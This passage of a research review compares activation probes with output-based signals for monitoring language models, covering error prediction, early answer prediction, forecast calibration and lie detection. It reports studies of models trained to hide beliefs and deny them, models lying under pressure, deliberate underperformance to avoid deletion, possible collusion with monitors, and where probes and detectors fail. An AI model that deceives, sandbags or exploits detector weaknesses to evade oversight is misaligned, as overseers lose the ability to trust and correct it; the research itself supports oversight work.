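The top choice's probability is a crude summary of the output, though. Entropy, −Σ p log p, also takes into account how the model spreads the rest of its probability. Adding entropy to the controls lowers GPT-2's partial correlation to 0.211. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the raw correlation is 0.650. It falls to 0.240 with the usual controls and to 0.103 when entropy is added. Most of what looked like extra information in Qwen's activations was therefore also available from the output distribution.

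A stricter test trains a small neural network on the last layer's activations to predict the same errors, and adds its prediction to the original controls. This leaves 0.14 for GPT-2 (0.10 in another set of runs). So the middle layer holds some information about coming errors that the network could not recover from the last layer. The network doesn't seem to have been too small, because widening it from 64 to 512 units made no difference on Qwen 2.5 7B.

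In some models, a probe adds almost nothing to the model's own confidence. The Pythia research models were all trained on the same text and come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The partial correlation is between 0.21 and 0.38 for six sizes and about 0.11 for the other two, which both have 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. Under the stricter test, the correlations for those two fall to 0.04 and 0.003.

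The value changes a lot during training, so the layout may not explain why some models seem to lack the signal. The larger of the two models, with 1.4 billion parameters, reached 0.31 early on, fell to 0.11, rose to 0.21 before the halfway point and ended at 0.11. A one-billion-parameter model fell to 0.13 during training before ending at 0.25. Stopping training at other points might have changed which models seem to lack the signal.

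The partial correlation also varies among commercial developers' open models. For Qwen 2.5, it stays between 0.21 and 0.28 from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For Llama, it is 0.29 at 1 billion parameters but only 0.09 at 3 billion and 8 billion. Mistral 7B has the same number of layers, heads and vector entries as Llama 3.1 8B, yet its partial correlation is 0.31, so layout alone can't explain the differences.

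An overseer can measure how many more errors a probe would catch by flagging the 20% of answers that the probe rates most suspect, doing the same with the confidence score, and counting the errors that only the probe flags. A partial correlation does not give this number. In tests with three models on reading comprehension, medical exam questions and common misconceptions, the errors that only the probe flagged made up 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors in seven of the nine combinations of model and question set, and less in the other two. The probes were trained on Wikipedia text, with no further training on the questions.

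A useless score would also catch some errors that confidence misses. If a random score flags a share f of the answers, and confidence catches a share c of the errors, then

errors caught only by the random score = f × (1 − c)

With f at 20% and c at 35%, this is 13% of all errors, about what the probes achieved. A proper comparison exists for GPT-2 on next-word prediction, where the random score catches 13.0% and the probe 14.9%. The question-answering tests have no such baseline, so they don't show that the probes beat chance. On confident falsehoods about common misconceptions, the probes had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.57.

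These measurements concern loss on ordinary text in models of up to 32 billion parameters, and they don't show how much a probe would add in detecting deception.

### Adding a probe to everything the output offers

A probe is more likely to add to the model's own confidence if it is trained on the errors the overseer cares about. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) trained such probes in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* and measured how much they add to a baseline much stronger than the top probability. They tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and writes its catalogue number. The response counts as an error if it contains a number that does not exist. The other task is a multiple-choice test.

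The baseline combines five classifiers. They use the answer itself, its length and format, its full text, the prompt, and a group of confidence signals that includes token scores and agreement among repeated samples. A final classifier learns how to weight their scores. Li, Ma and Wang then added a sixth score, from a linear probe on the activations 70% of the way through the layers, and measured the change in AUROC.

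| Model and task | Output baseline | Probe alone | Both | Gain | Share of the remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 14% |
| Llama, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 | 17% |

The probe looks strongest on recall, but adds least to the baseline there. Li, Ma and Wang say this is because the baseline is already close to 1, which leaves little room for improvement. The last column divides each gain by the distance between the baseline and a perfect score. The result is about the same in all four cases, which supports their explanation.

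The recall baseline also has an advantage that an overseer might not have. The same catalogue numbers can appear in the training and test data, so a classifier can learn which ones are fake. For Qwen, a classifier given only the numbers reached an AUROC of 0.983. On numbers that weren't in the training data, the baseline might do worse and the probe might add more, but the data don't allow an estimate.

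The multiple-choice gains depend on how much of the response the baseline includes. Llama tends to explain its choice, while Qwen usually gives just a letter. When the baseline included the text of the chosen option but not the full response, the probe's gain for Llama was 0.060 instead of 0.039. Removing the confidence signals also raised the gain for both models, although the combined detector got worse. A large gain from a probe can therefore indicate a weak baseline.

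Llama 3.1 8B gained the most from a probe here, although it is one of the models whose activations add almost nothing to confidence on next-word prediction. The two results don't contradict each other, because they use different versions of the model and different labels. They suggest that a probe can still help with a model whose activations add little on next-word prediction.

A single confidence score sometimes matches a probe. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compared the two as predictors of whether a model's code was correct. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe had an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.703 for the log-probability of the code. For DiffuCoder, a model that refines a whole text in several passes instead of writing it from left to right, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.838 for token entropy. The probe and the confidence score could still make different errors,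 so using both might work better than using either alone.

### Putting the question to GPT-4o

The readouts so far measure the confidence behind an answer. An overseer can also ask the model directly about the property of interest, and Tillman and Mossing, at OpenAI, compared probes with this approach on a snapshot of GPT-4o. They had four tasks:

- Two tasks were to detect harassment and violence in a set of 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand.
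- Another was to detect wrong answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions selected to be hard for GPT-4o.
- The last was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

The output readout is the difference between the Yes and No logits for a question such as whether the passage contains violence. The plain probe is a logistic regression on the activation at the last token of the passage, 75% of the way through the layers. The prompted probe is the same, except that the question follows the passage, so the probe reads the activation just before the model answers.

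They also trained probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The aim is for single directions to match recognisable concepts. Their autoencoder had about 512,000 directions, of which around 64 were active at each token. For each direction, the method takes the highest value in the passage. The probe uses the 1,000 directions whose values differ most between the positive and negative training examples.

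The best method depended on the amount of training data. With few labelled examples, the prompted probe was the strongest probe on most tasks. With many, the autoencoder probe performed about as well, and all three kinds of probe could outperform the readout. Film reviews were an exception, where the autoencoder probe lagged when examples were scarce. Tillman and Mossing suspect that the last token sums up the sentiment of a review, so values from the other tokens mostly add noise. An autoencoder probe that used only the last token did better.

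They also trained probes on one kind of passage and tested them on another, either across languages or between single messages and conversations. They compared prompted and autoencoder probes with plain probes that did equally well on the kind used for training. On the new kind, prompted probes did as well as the plain probes or better in all four comparisons, while autoencoder probes did worse in two of the four. The question seems to lead the model to gather the relevant information at the last token, which would explain why a prompted probe needs fewer examples and depends less on the kind of text.

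Probes had their largest advantage on SimpleQA, where all three kinds were substantially better than the readout. This may be partly because Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions where all five were right or all five were wrong. A probe could then do well by learning which topics GPT-4o knows little about, without assessing the particular answer. The training and test data shared no questions, but they could share topics.

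To test whether the readout and the probe complement each other, a second classifier was trained on the prompted probe's score and the readout's Yes–No difference. It barely outperformed the stronger of the two. On a task like SimpleQA, where the probe does far better than the readout, adding the probe to the readout therefore helps a lot, but the readout adds almost nothing to the probe.

The test also provides little evidence about plain probes. A prompted probe reads the model's computation shortly before the model answers Yes or No, so the probe's score and the readout's come from the same attempt to answer the question. A plain probe reads activations from before the question is asked, and its mistakes may overlap less with the readout's.

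Tillman and Mossing think their results understate how well the readout can do, because they put little effort into wording the question and did not let the model reason before answering. Reasoning might help the readout more than the probes, though they note it could also put more information into the activations the probes read. Adding up to 32 labelled examples to the prompt did not help, and on harassment and violence more examples tended to make the readout worse.

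They did not compare any of these methods with a model fine-tuned for the task. Anecdotally, a much smaller moderation model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on a larger dataset matched or slightly beat the best of them on harassment and violence. They also warn that a monitoring question could trigger a model disposed to collude, a risk that a plain probe avoids.

### Confidence in the answer or an answer about confidence

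The advantage of a probe over a Yes–No question may come from the choice of readout. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested two readouts and a trained monitor on the same cases. They showed four open models forum posts asking whether the poster had behaved badly, with a hint about the answer the user would like. For cases where the model gave the hinted answer, the task was to predict whether it would have answered differently without the hint.

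One readout asks the model exactly that. The other is the answer margin, which uses the probabilities the model had when it gave its original answer:

margin = log P(other answer) − log P(hinted answer)

If the hinted answer had a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.45, the margin is −0.20, and a small effect from the hint could have determined the model's answer. If the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the margin is −4.6, and the model would probably have given the same answer without the hint.

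The trained monitor is a set of extra weights throughout the model that switch on after the conversation ends. It can use the stored results from every layer, so it has more information than a linear probe.

| Model | Asking the model | Answer margin | Trained monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

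Most of the trained monitor's advantage over the model's reply to the question disappears when the margin is the baseline. An overseer who compared the monitor only with the reply would therefore overestimate how much hidden information the activations hold. Tillman and Mossing compared their probes only with answers to a question, so on SimpleQA the log-probability of GPT-4o's own answer might have closed part of the gap, but finding out how much would require running that comparison.

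Judged by AUROC alone, the margin looks slightly better than it is. For Gemma-4-12B, the precision averaged over all thresholds was 0.77 for the margin and 0.94 for the trained monitor, while their AUROCs were much closer, at 0.93 and 0.98.

The margin is also least reliable on unstable cases, where rewording the post changes whether the hint makes a difference. Oldfield and colleagues reworded every post and found that the margin's AUROC was lower on the unstable posts than on the rest for every model, by up to 0.275. The trained monitor also did worse on these posts, but it still outperformed the margin on all four models, often by more than it did overall. Unstable posts are a minority of the data, so an average over all cases does not show this.

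Some of what the margin misses can be recovered without the original activations. Oldfield and colleagues pasted the whole conversation as plain text into a new message, ran the model on it, and trained another monitor on the resulting activations. This monitor had an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97. The monitor trained on the original activations was consistently better, but only by about 0.01. So most of what a trained monitor adds here is a better interpretation of the conversation, which another model could perhaps learn from the transcript.

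The margin works well in this experiment because the model chooses between two one-word answers without reasoning first. Oldfield and colleagues caution that it may not generalise to behaviour that spans many steps, where no single token expresses the decision.

### Errors that leave the model confident

The model's confidence overlaps with a probe for wrong answers because both respond to the model's uncertainty. There is less reason to expect an overlap when the probe is trained to detect something that does not make the model uncertain. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) studied such a case by giving models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and planting a wrong result in an earlier step, as if the model had made the mistake itself. It tested whether a linear probe could distinguish these contexts from otherwise identical ones with the right result.

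The probe had an AUROC above 0.98 in every model tested, from 3 to 8 billion parameters. The best of six scores from the output distribution, which included entropy and average log-probability, reached only 0.57 to 0.69. The models were almost as confident when continuing from the wrong number as from the right one. The probe also generalised to errors it was not trained on, still reaching at least 0.91 when a type of error, such as results ten times too large, was left out of its training.

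This is the clearest case where the model's confidence can't replace a probe, but the comparison is uneven. The probe learned from labelled examples of planted errors, while entropy and log-probability measure general uncertainty about the next words. It would be fairer to compare the probe with a Yes–No readout on whether the earlier step was right. Such a readout nearly matched the probe when Villuri and colleagues tested the larger Qwen model on logical conclusions. An overseer could also find the planted errors with a calculator, since the numbers are in the text.

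Goel and colleagues found that the probe's score for a planted wrong number did not predict whether the error would spoil the final answer, which some models still got right. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, about chance. The probe was trained on planted errors, so one trained on spoiled answers might do better. Even without a planted error, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems, so there were few cases where the error could change the outcome.

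An overseer who used this probe to stop bad answers would therefore intervene in the wrong places. When Goel and colleagues had the model redo the previous step each time the probe detected an error, this made correct answers wrong about as often as it corrected wrong ones. Sampling several continuations and keeping the one with the lowest probe score worked better. On Llama-3.1-8B, it corrected four answers and made none wrong, which is encouraging, but four is a very small number.

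### Hard questions and wrong answers

Question difficulty can also make a probe look more informative than it is. A model makes more errors on hard questions than on easy ones, so a probe that has learned to recognise hard questions will predict errors well without detecting anything about a particular answer. Because output confidence only partly reflects difficulty, the probe then seems to add information to it.

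*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass each token through the same layers several times. It tests whether activations early in the reasoning predict a correct answer better than text length and the model's confidence do. Once the baseline included question difficulty, the activations added little when comparing answers to different questions, but they could still help tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

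Tillman and Mossing compared answers to different SimpleQA questions, so differences in difficulty could explain some of their probes' lead. *Inside-Out* also found a large advantage for probes on factual questions, but it ranked right and wrong answers to the same question, so difficulty can't explain that advantage. A poor choice of readout is also a less likely explanation, because the paper's output baselines included both the probability of the answer and P(True). Villuri and colleagues' objection about clues in the wording of the answers still applies.

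The relevant comparison depends on how an overseer will use the probe. A probe that recognises hard questions is useful for sending doubtful answers to a human, though an estimate of difficulty from past results might work as well without access to activations. When the overseer is choosing the best of several sampled answers to one question, a probe helps only if it distinguishes between the answers, because the question's difficulty is the same for all of them.

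## Direct comparisons on early answers, forecasts and lies

How much a probe seems to add depends on which signal it is compared with, so the most informative experiments test several signals on the same cases. Researchers have done this for predicting a model's answer before it finishes reasoning, judging its forecasts and detecting its lies.

### Predicting the answer from part of the reasoning

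*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) tested how early in a chain of thought an overseer can tell which answer the model will give. It used two open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion), and two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

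They cut each chain of thought at many points and predicted the final answer from the part before the cut, using three methods:

- An attention probe read the activations of every token up to the cut. Its training data were partial chains of thought, of random length, on other MMLU-Redux questions.
- Forced answering ended the reasoning at the cut and compared the probabilities of the letters A to D.
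- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text up to the cut and named the answer the model was heading for, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

A prediction counted as right if it matched the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, and the monitor matched them only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues call the first pattern performative reasoning, because the model keeps writing as if it were undecided. On a question about the term "New World Order", for example, the probe gave R1's final answer a probability above 90% from the first step, but R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe favoured one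 option until R1 wrote, around step 38, that Python 3 treats the code differently from Python 2. The probe and the text then both switched to another option.

To measure the pattern, they compared how steeply each method's accuracy rises over the chain of thought. If the probe's accuracy rose from 0.8 at the start to 1 at the end and the monitor's rose from 0.4 to 1, their average slopes would differ by 0.4. A difference near zero means both gain about equally from the added text. The table gives these differences, and its last column lists which method was right more often when the probe and the forced answer disagreed.

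| Model and questions | Probe vs monitor | Forced answer vs monitor | Right more often in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 | Forced answer early on, with a shrinking lead |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 | Forced answer, slightly |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 | Probe |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 | Forced answer |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose differences on GPQA-Diamond are more than half as large as those on MMLU-Redux. The measure also does not detect a constant gap, so a monitor that trailed the probe by 0.3 throughout would get a difference of zero.

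The monitor's instructions probably explain part of the gap on MMLU-Redux. Boppana and colleagues told it not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. Without those rules, Gemini could have answered the easy questions from its own knowledge and would often have picked the same option as R1, since both would usually be right. So the gap shows that the text does not yet state a preference, but it doesn't show that the answer can't be predicted from the text.

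An answer that the probe predicts early might also be a first guess that the model might still revise. But in 215 of 522 chains of thought by R1 on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden insight at 2.0% of steps in these chains and 4.5% in the others, which suggests that such moments usually reflect real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues also tried to match individual moments to jumps in the probe's prediction, but the results changed with the model, the questions and the number of steps allowed between a moment and a jump.

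### Choosing between the probe and the forced answer

Neither method is consistently better in the table. Forced answering needs no training, and when the two methods disagreed, it was right more often than the probe in three of the four combinations. Its advantage on GPQA-Diamond may exist because the probe was trained only on MMLU-Redux. Averaged over all positions, the transferred probe predicted R1's answer 67.8% of the time and GPT-OSS's 50.7%. Further training on about 20 GPQA-Diamond questions changed these figures by at most 0.2 points. The comparison slightly favours the probe, because Boppana and colleagues report results from whichever layer did best on the test questions.

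Forced answering would have easily outperformed a simpler probe. A linear probe on a single token's activation predicted R1's answer on MMLU-Redux 31.9% of the time, barely above chance, while the attention probe reached 88.0%. Apparently, only some tokens carry information about the answer, so a probe needs access to the whole text to find it.

Boppana and colleagues also trained an attention probe on random labels. It scored 28.2%, which they take as evidence that the real probe only reads out an answer and does not work one out. But random labels can't teach a probe to answer questions, so this probe would have failed even if the real one did work out answers. The real probe's small size is better evidence for their claim, because a probe that only weights the tokens and adds them up has little capacity to solve exam questions.

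Forced answering works less well on small models. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux test on four smaller models trained on R1's outputs. At 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the probe did better than forced answering throughout the reasoning. At 14 and 32 billion, the two were similar in the first half, but then forced answering became less accurate even as the model got closer to its answer. The likely reason is that cutting the reasoning short takes the model off-policy. A small model forced to answer mid-calculation may choose whatever fits the last few lines, so a wrong forced answer from such a model isn't a reliable sign that it is still undecided.

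An accurate early prediction can also save computation. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's answer, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. Stopping early like this relies on a well-calibrated probe. The probe for R1 was well calibrated on both sets, but the probe for GPT-OSS was overconfident on GPQA-Diamond.

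### Confidence in forecasts

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared signals on questions about news events, which a model usually has to answer from incomplete evidence, unlike exam questions, whose answers it has often learned in training. Most of the experiments used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to make forecasts. It receives a question, usually with five news articles, and writes its reasoning, a short answer and the probability that the answer is right.

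That stated probability is the easiest signal to obtain, because it is part of the text. Sarfati and colleagues compared it with a probe trained to predict whether the answer would be right. Their best probe measures how directions in the activations vary together over the text. On 3,020 responses to 302 questions, both signals had an AUROC of about 0.76, but the calibration error was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated probability. Answers that the model gave a probability of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those it gave 75% were right 44% of the time.

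The two signals ranked answers equally well, so the probe's only advantage here is better calibration, which an overseer could get more simply by rescaling the stated probabilities. Rescaling could use the same thousands of forecasts with known outcomes that are needed to train the probe. Sarfati and colleagues tried it on mathematics problems, with a model trained to state its confidence well, and the rescaled probabilities had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 compared with 0.143). But rescaling can't fix a poor ranking, and on a separate set of questions from Al Jazeera the stated probability had an AUROC of only 0.587.

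The probe ranked better than the stated probabilities for two models without special training in forecasting. Its AUROC was 0.768 against 0.669 for GLM-4.7-Flash, and 0.783 against 0.691 for GLM-4.5-Air. The reasoning sometimes already contained a draft of the answer or the probability, which the probe could have picked up. In responses without such drafts, the probe led by 0.110 for Air and by 0.055 for Flash, though the lead for Flash could be chance.

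For the 8B forecaster, most of what the probe detects seems to be a property of the question. Probes that read only the prompt, where the activations are the same for all ten responses to a question, already had an AUROC of about 0.76, so the reasoning added almost nothing to the ranking. One important property is whether the articles mention the right answer. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when they did and 26% to 33% when they did not.

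Token probabilities also did worse than a probe on the mathematics problems. On 580 responses to competition problems, a probe that read the activation just before the final answer had an AUROC of 0.894 for ordinary Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.752 for the log-probability of the whole response. For the model with confidence training, the figures were 0.929 and 0.865. These are large leads, but the whole-response score includes many tokens that have little to do with whether the answer is right. Oldfield and colleagues' results with the answer margin suggest that token probabilities read at the answer itself might have come closer to the probe.

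### Forecasts without the reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues tested forced answering on a larger forecaster, with 32 billion parameters, so the results are not directly comparable with the probe's. They gave the model an empty chain of thought so that it had to answer at once, then compared its answer with those from ten ordinary runs. The forced answer matched the most common answer from those runs on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two sets from other sources.

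The model's ordinary runs also differ from one another, so a complete run would not always match its usual forecast either. In the 8B forecaster, single runs gave that model's most common answer 66% of the time at the lowest temperature tried, and less often at higher ones. If the larger model varies as much, a forced answer, with its 67% match, may be about as good a guide to its usual forecast as one complete run, and it takes 50 to 70 times less computation.

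The model's stated confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the test questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning 4% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

The probabilities of several candidate answers give more information than the forced answer alone. Sarfati and colleagues divided questions into thirds by the entropy over the eight most likely answers. In the third with the lowest entropy, the model was right 54% of the time without reasoning and 56% with it. Reasoning raised accuracy from 35% to 39% in the middle third and from 9% to 13% in the highest. They also trained a small classifier on entropy and three related measures to decide when the model could skip its reasoning, which saved 30% to 47% of the tokens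 with no measurable loss of accuracy. This result is close to what Boppana and colleagues achieved with a probe, but the classifier needs access only to token probabilities.

Sarfati and colleagues also describe their probes as lie detectors, which goes further than their evidence. They removed one news article at a time from the 8B model's prompt and recorded how far the stated probability moved. It moved by more than five percentage points in 460 cases, and in 107 of these the reasoning text changed no more than it would between ordinary runs. The probe's score still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107 cases. So the activations reflect an influence that the reasoning doesn't show. But the stated probability also shows this influence, and the researchers used its movement to find these cases. Nor is failing to mention an article a lie, since the model hasn't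 said anything false.

### The first lie detectors

Most studies of lying take as the model's belief whatever it consistently answers without pressure to lie.

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, started from the idea that a model that has just lied will answer later questions differently. After a suspected lie, they asked the model the same 48 yes-or-no questions, each in a separate copy of the conversation. Some concerned lying, some were factual, and some had no right answer, such as a request to choose randomly between yes and no. A logistic regression combined the replies into one score.

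They trained it only on lies that GPT-3.5 told when instructed to. It was almost perfect on new topics and had an AUROC of 0.76 in role-played scenarios where lying served a goal, such as selling a phone with a weak battery. Using the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the written reply improved nearly every result. In the role-played scenarios, this raised the AUROC for the questions without a right answer from 0.62 to 0.81. A model may write "yes" whether or not it has lied, but with a slightly different probability.

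The score correlated at between 0.84 and 0.96 with the chance that the model would lie in its next answers. It therefore measures an inclination to keep lying more than the lie itself. It gives a false alarm when a model has instructions to lie but hasn't yet done so, and it can miss a lie if the model then gets instructions to be truthful.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, much as Bajwa and Poesio did later. They reported catching at least 96% of lies at a false-positive rate of 1%. A replication by the UK AI Security Institute found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the detector averages over a whole response. Correcting this reduced the share of lies caught in a set of role-played scenarios to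 73.2%.

In November 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues published *Liars' Bench*, a collection of several kinds of lies told by open models. Both types of detector did little better than chance in many of its settings. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes some of these. In one, a user announces a harmful purpose and the model pretends not to know the answer. In another, the model deliberately chooses a different answer from its usual one.

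Some of these settings have weaknesses that could make a detector look better or worse than it is. In the setting with pretended ignorance, *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) found that 125 of 139 lies by Llama were denials of knowledge, so simply checking whether a reply contains such a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without access to activations. The labels in the other setting are unreliable. When the UK institute had a second model review the Llama examples, it disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels.

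### Models with verified beliefs

In the institute's study *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or hide something, and found little evidence that most of them believe the opposite of what they say. The models' false statements may therefore be sincere or reflexive rather than lies.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms of their own from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some act on a hidden belief that the user is female, or that the user is male, and deny having it. Others give wrong answers to mathematics questions in English, invent citations or subtly promote themselves. To make each one, they wrote instructions describing the behaviour, collected responses to about 2,000 questions, and trained the model to respond that way without the instructions. The finished models reason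 openly about the hidden behaviour in their chain of thought but deny it in their replies.

Cooney and colleagues kept only lies where the model's reasoning clearly showed a belief that contradicted its answer. They also tested whether the belief affected other tasks, which would not be expected if the model had only learned to deny something. For example, a model with the belief that the user was female translated "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine form "allée". The belief affected the gender models' output in 60% of cases for the older Qwen version and 78% for the newer one.

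Varied Deception, a set of prompted lies built for comparison, has about 5,000 answers to trivia questions that the model can answer correctly, given under 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying.

They tested four detectors:

- The chain-of-thought judge is GPT-5.5 Pro. It reads the reasoning and the reply, without the system prompt, and rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.
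- The Apollo probe follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and averages its score over the tokens of the reply.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation at the yes or no with which the model answers the question "Did you lie?".
- The logprob classifier follows Pacchiardi and colleagues, with 50 unrelated questions.

The logprob classifier has 51 fitted parameters. Its inputs are 50 differences between the log-probabilities of yes and no, and logistic regression learns a weight for each difference, plus a constant, from at least 1,000 lies and 1,000 honest answers. The classifier uses only the output distribution, but because its parameters are fitted, it isn't an output readout and can fail on new kinds of lie for the same reasons as a probe. Cooney and colleagues did not test an untrained readout, such as the difference in log-probability between yes and no after "Did you lie?", so their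 results don't show how one would have done.

Another version of the classifier takes the activations at the answers to the 50 questions instead of the log-probabilities. On prompted lies, its median balanced accuracy was 0.76, compared with 0.81 for the original. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The activations contain far more numbers than the 50 log-probability differences, so the larger classifier may have overfitted.

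### Stronger models and prompted lies

Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and an index of general capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. This is encouraging for detecting prompted lies.

Part of this trend for the judge comes from whether the model writes a chain of thought. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 and three older Gemma models, which are not reasoning models, and at least 0.74 on all the others. Of these four models, the ones with a capability score rank among the lowest in the study. On Llama 3.3, the Apollo probe and the logprob classifier both reached 0.84 while the judge reached 0.53, so a signal from the computation helps most when the model writes no reasoning for the judge to read.

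### Trained lies

On the trained model organisms, every detector except the judge got much worse. The table gives medians for the three fitted detectors. The judge's two values for prompted lies come from the two Qwen models before the training.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
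| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Logprob classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.82 | – | – |

Part of the drop comes from the thresholds. Cooney and colleagues set them so that each fitted detector flagged 1% of replies to ordinary requests. If the false-positive rate stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that the Apollo probe caught only about 5% of the lies. Its AUROC was still 0.75, the same as the Did-You-Lie probe's. An overseer with some honest answers to similar questions could choose a better threshold and recover part of the loss for both probes. This would help the logprob classifier less, because its ranking also got much worse.

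Cooney and colleagues checked whether the training or the type of lie caused the poor results. They instructed a Qwen model that had not been specially trained to hold the belief about the user's gender and deny it. The Apollo probe and the logprob classifier again did no better than chance at their thresholds, so they fail on this type of lie even without the special training. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the instructed lies. Its drop on the trained models therefore seems to come from the training, even though Cooney and colleagues fitted a new probe to each one.

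The Apollo probe may have learned to detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself, a risk with any probe trained on instructed lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested such probes on replies that models wrote in a game and found that the probes did not consistently rank lies above honest replies. In a control experiment, probes still distinguished honest from deceptive instructions when the reply made no claim that could be true or false.

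The test favors the judge, which scored 0.82, because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies that the chain of thought reveals, and the judge reads the chain of thought. The test excludes lies that a model told without writing about them. The results also come from one training method applied to two closely related models.

### Lies that models tell under pressure

One explanation for such failures is that detectors learn from artificial lies. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested this explanation with lies that models produced themselves in 12 settings. The researchers asked a model the same question twice, first neutrally and then under some pressure to lie, and looked for contradictions. For example, a model playing a family's spokesperson denied a conviction that it had confirmed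 earlier. Another model chose a bad chess move after reading that its developers would delete it if it played too well.

They then fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter. This detector uses output probabilities, but only after training has changed the model's own weights. On the types of lie included in training, its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than simply asking the model, and more training didn't help. Transfer seemed to depend on surface similarity between the lies. Training on denials of one ability helped to detect denials of another, but detectors trained on other types of lie almost never caught deliberate underperformance.

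Training on the models' own lies was therefore not enough. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports a similar result for probes. It compared spontaneous lies with truthful responses to the same scenarios. Probes trained on the model's own responses ranked the lie higher 61% of the time for the 8-billion-parameter model and 72% for the 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 54% and 53% for probes trained on a fixed dataset. Training on the model's own responses helped, but the probes still scored far below the 90% or more that they reached on prompted lies.

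Asking a larger model worked much better. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without training for the task. Across model sizes, questions about "the AI in this conversation" worked better than questions about the model's own honesty. A model playing a role may keep playing it when asked about itself.

The labels may have favored the large models, however. GPT-5 made the final decision on what counted as a lie, using the transcript and additional information, and changed about a quarter of the original labels. Another large model that reads the same transcript may agree with GPT-5 because both respond to the same features of the text. Hopkins and colleagues say they find it hard to trust even their best labels.

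The study did not test probes, so it doesn't compare activations with outputs. It does show that an output-based detector trained on particular lies can fail to generalise, much as a probe can.

### The July 2026 contest

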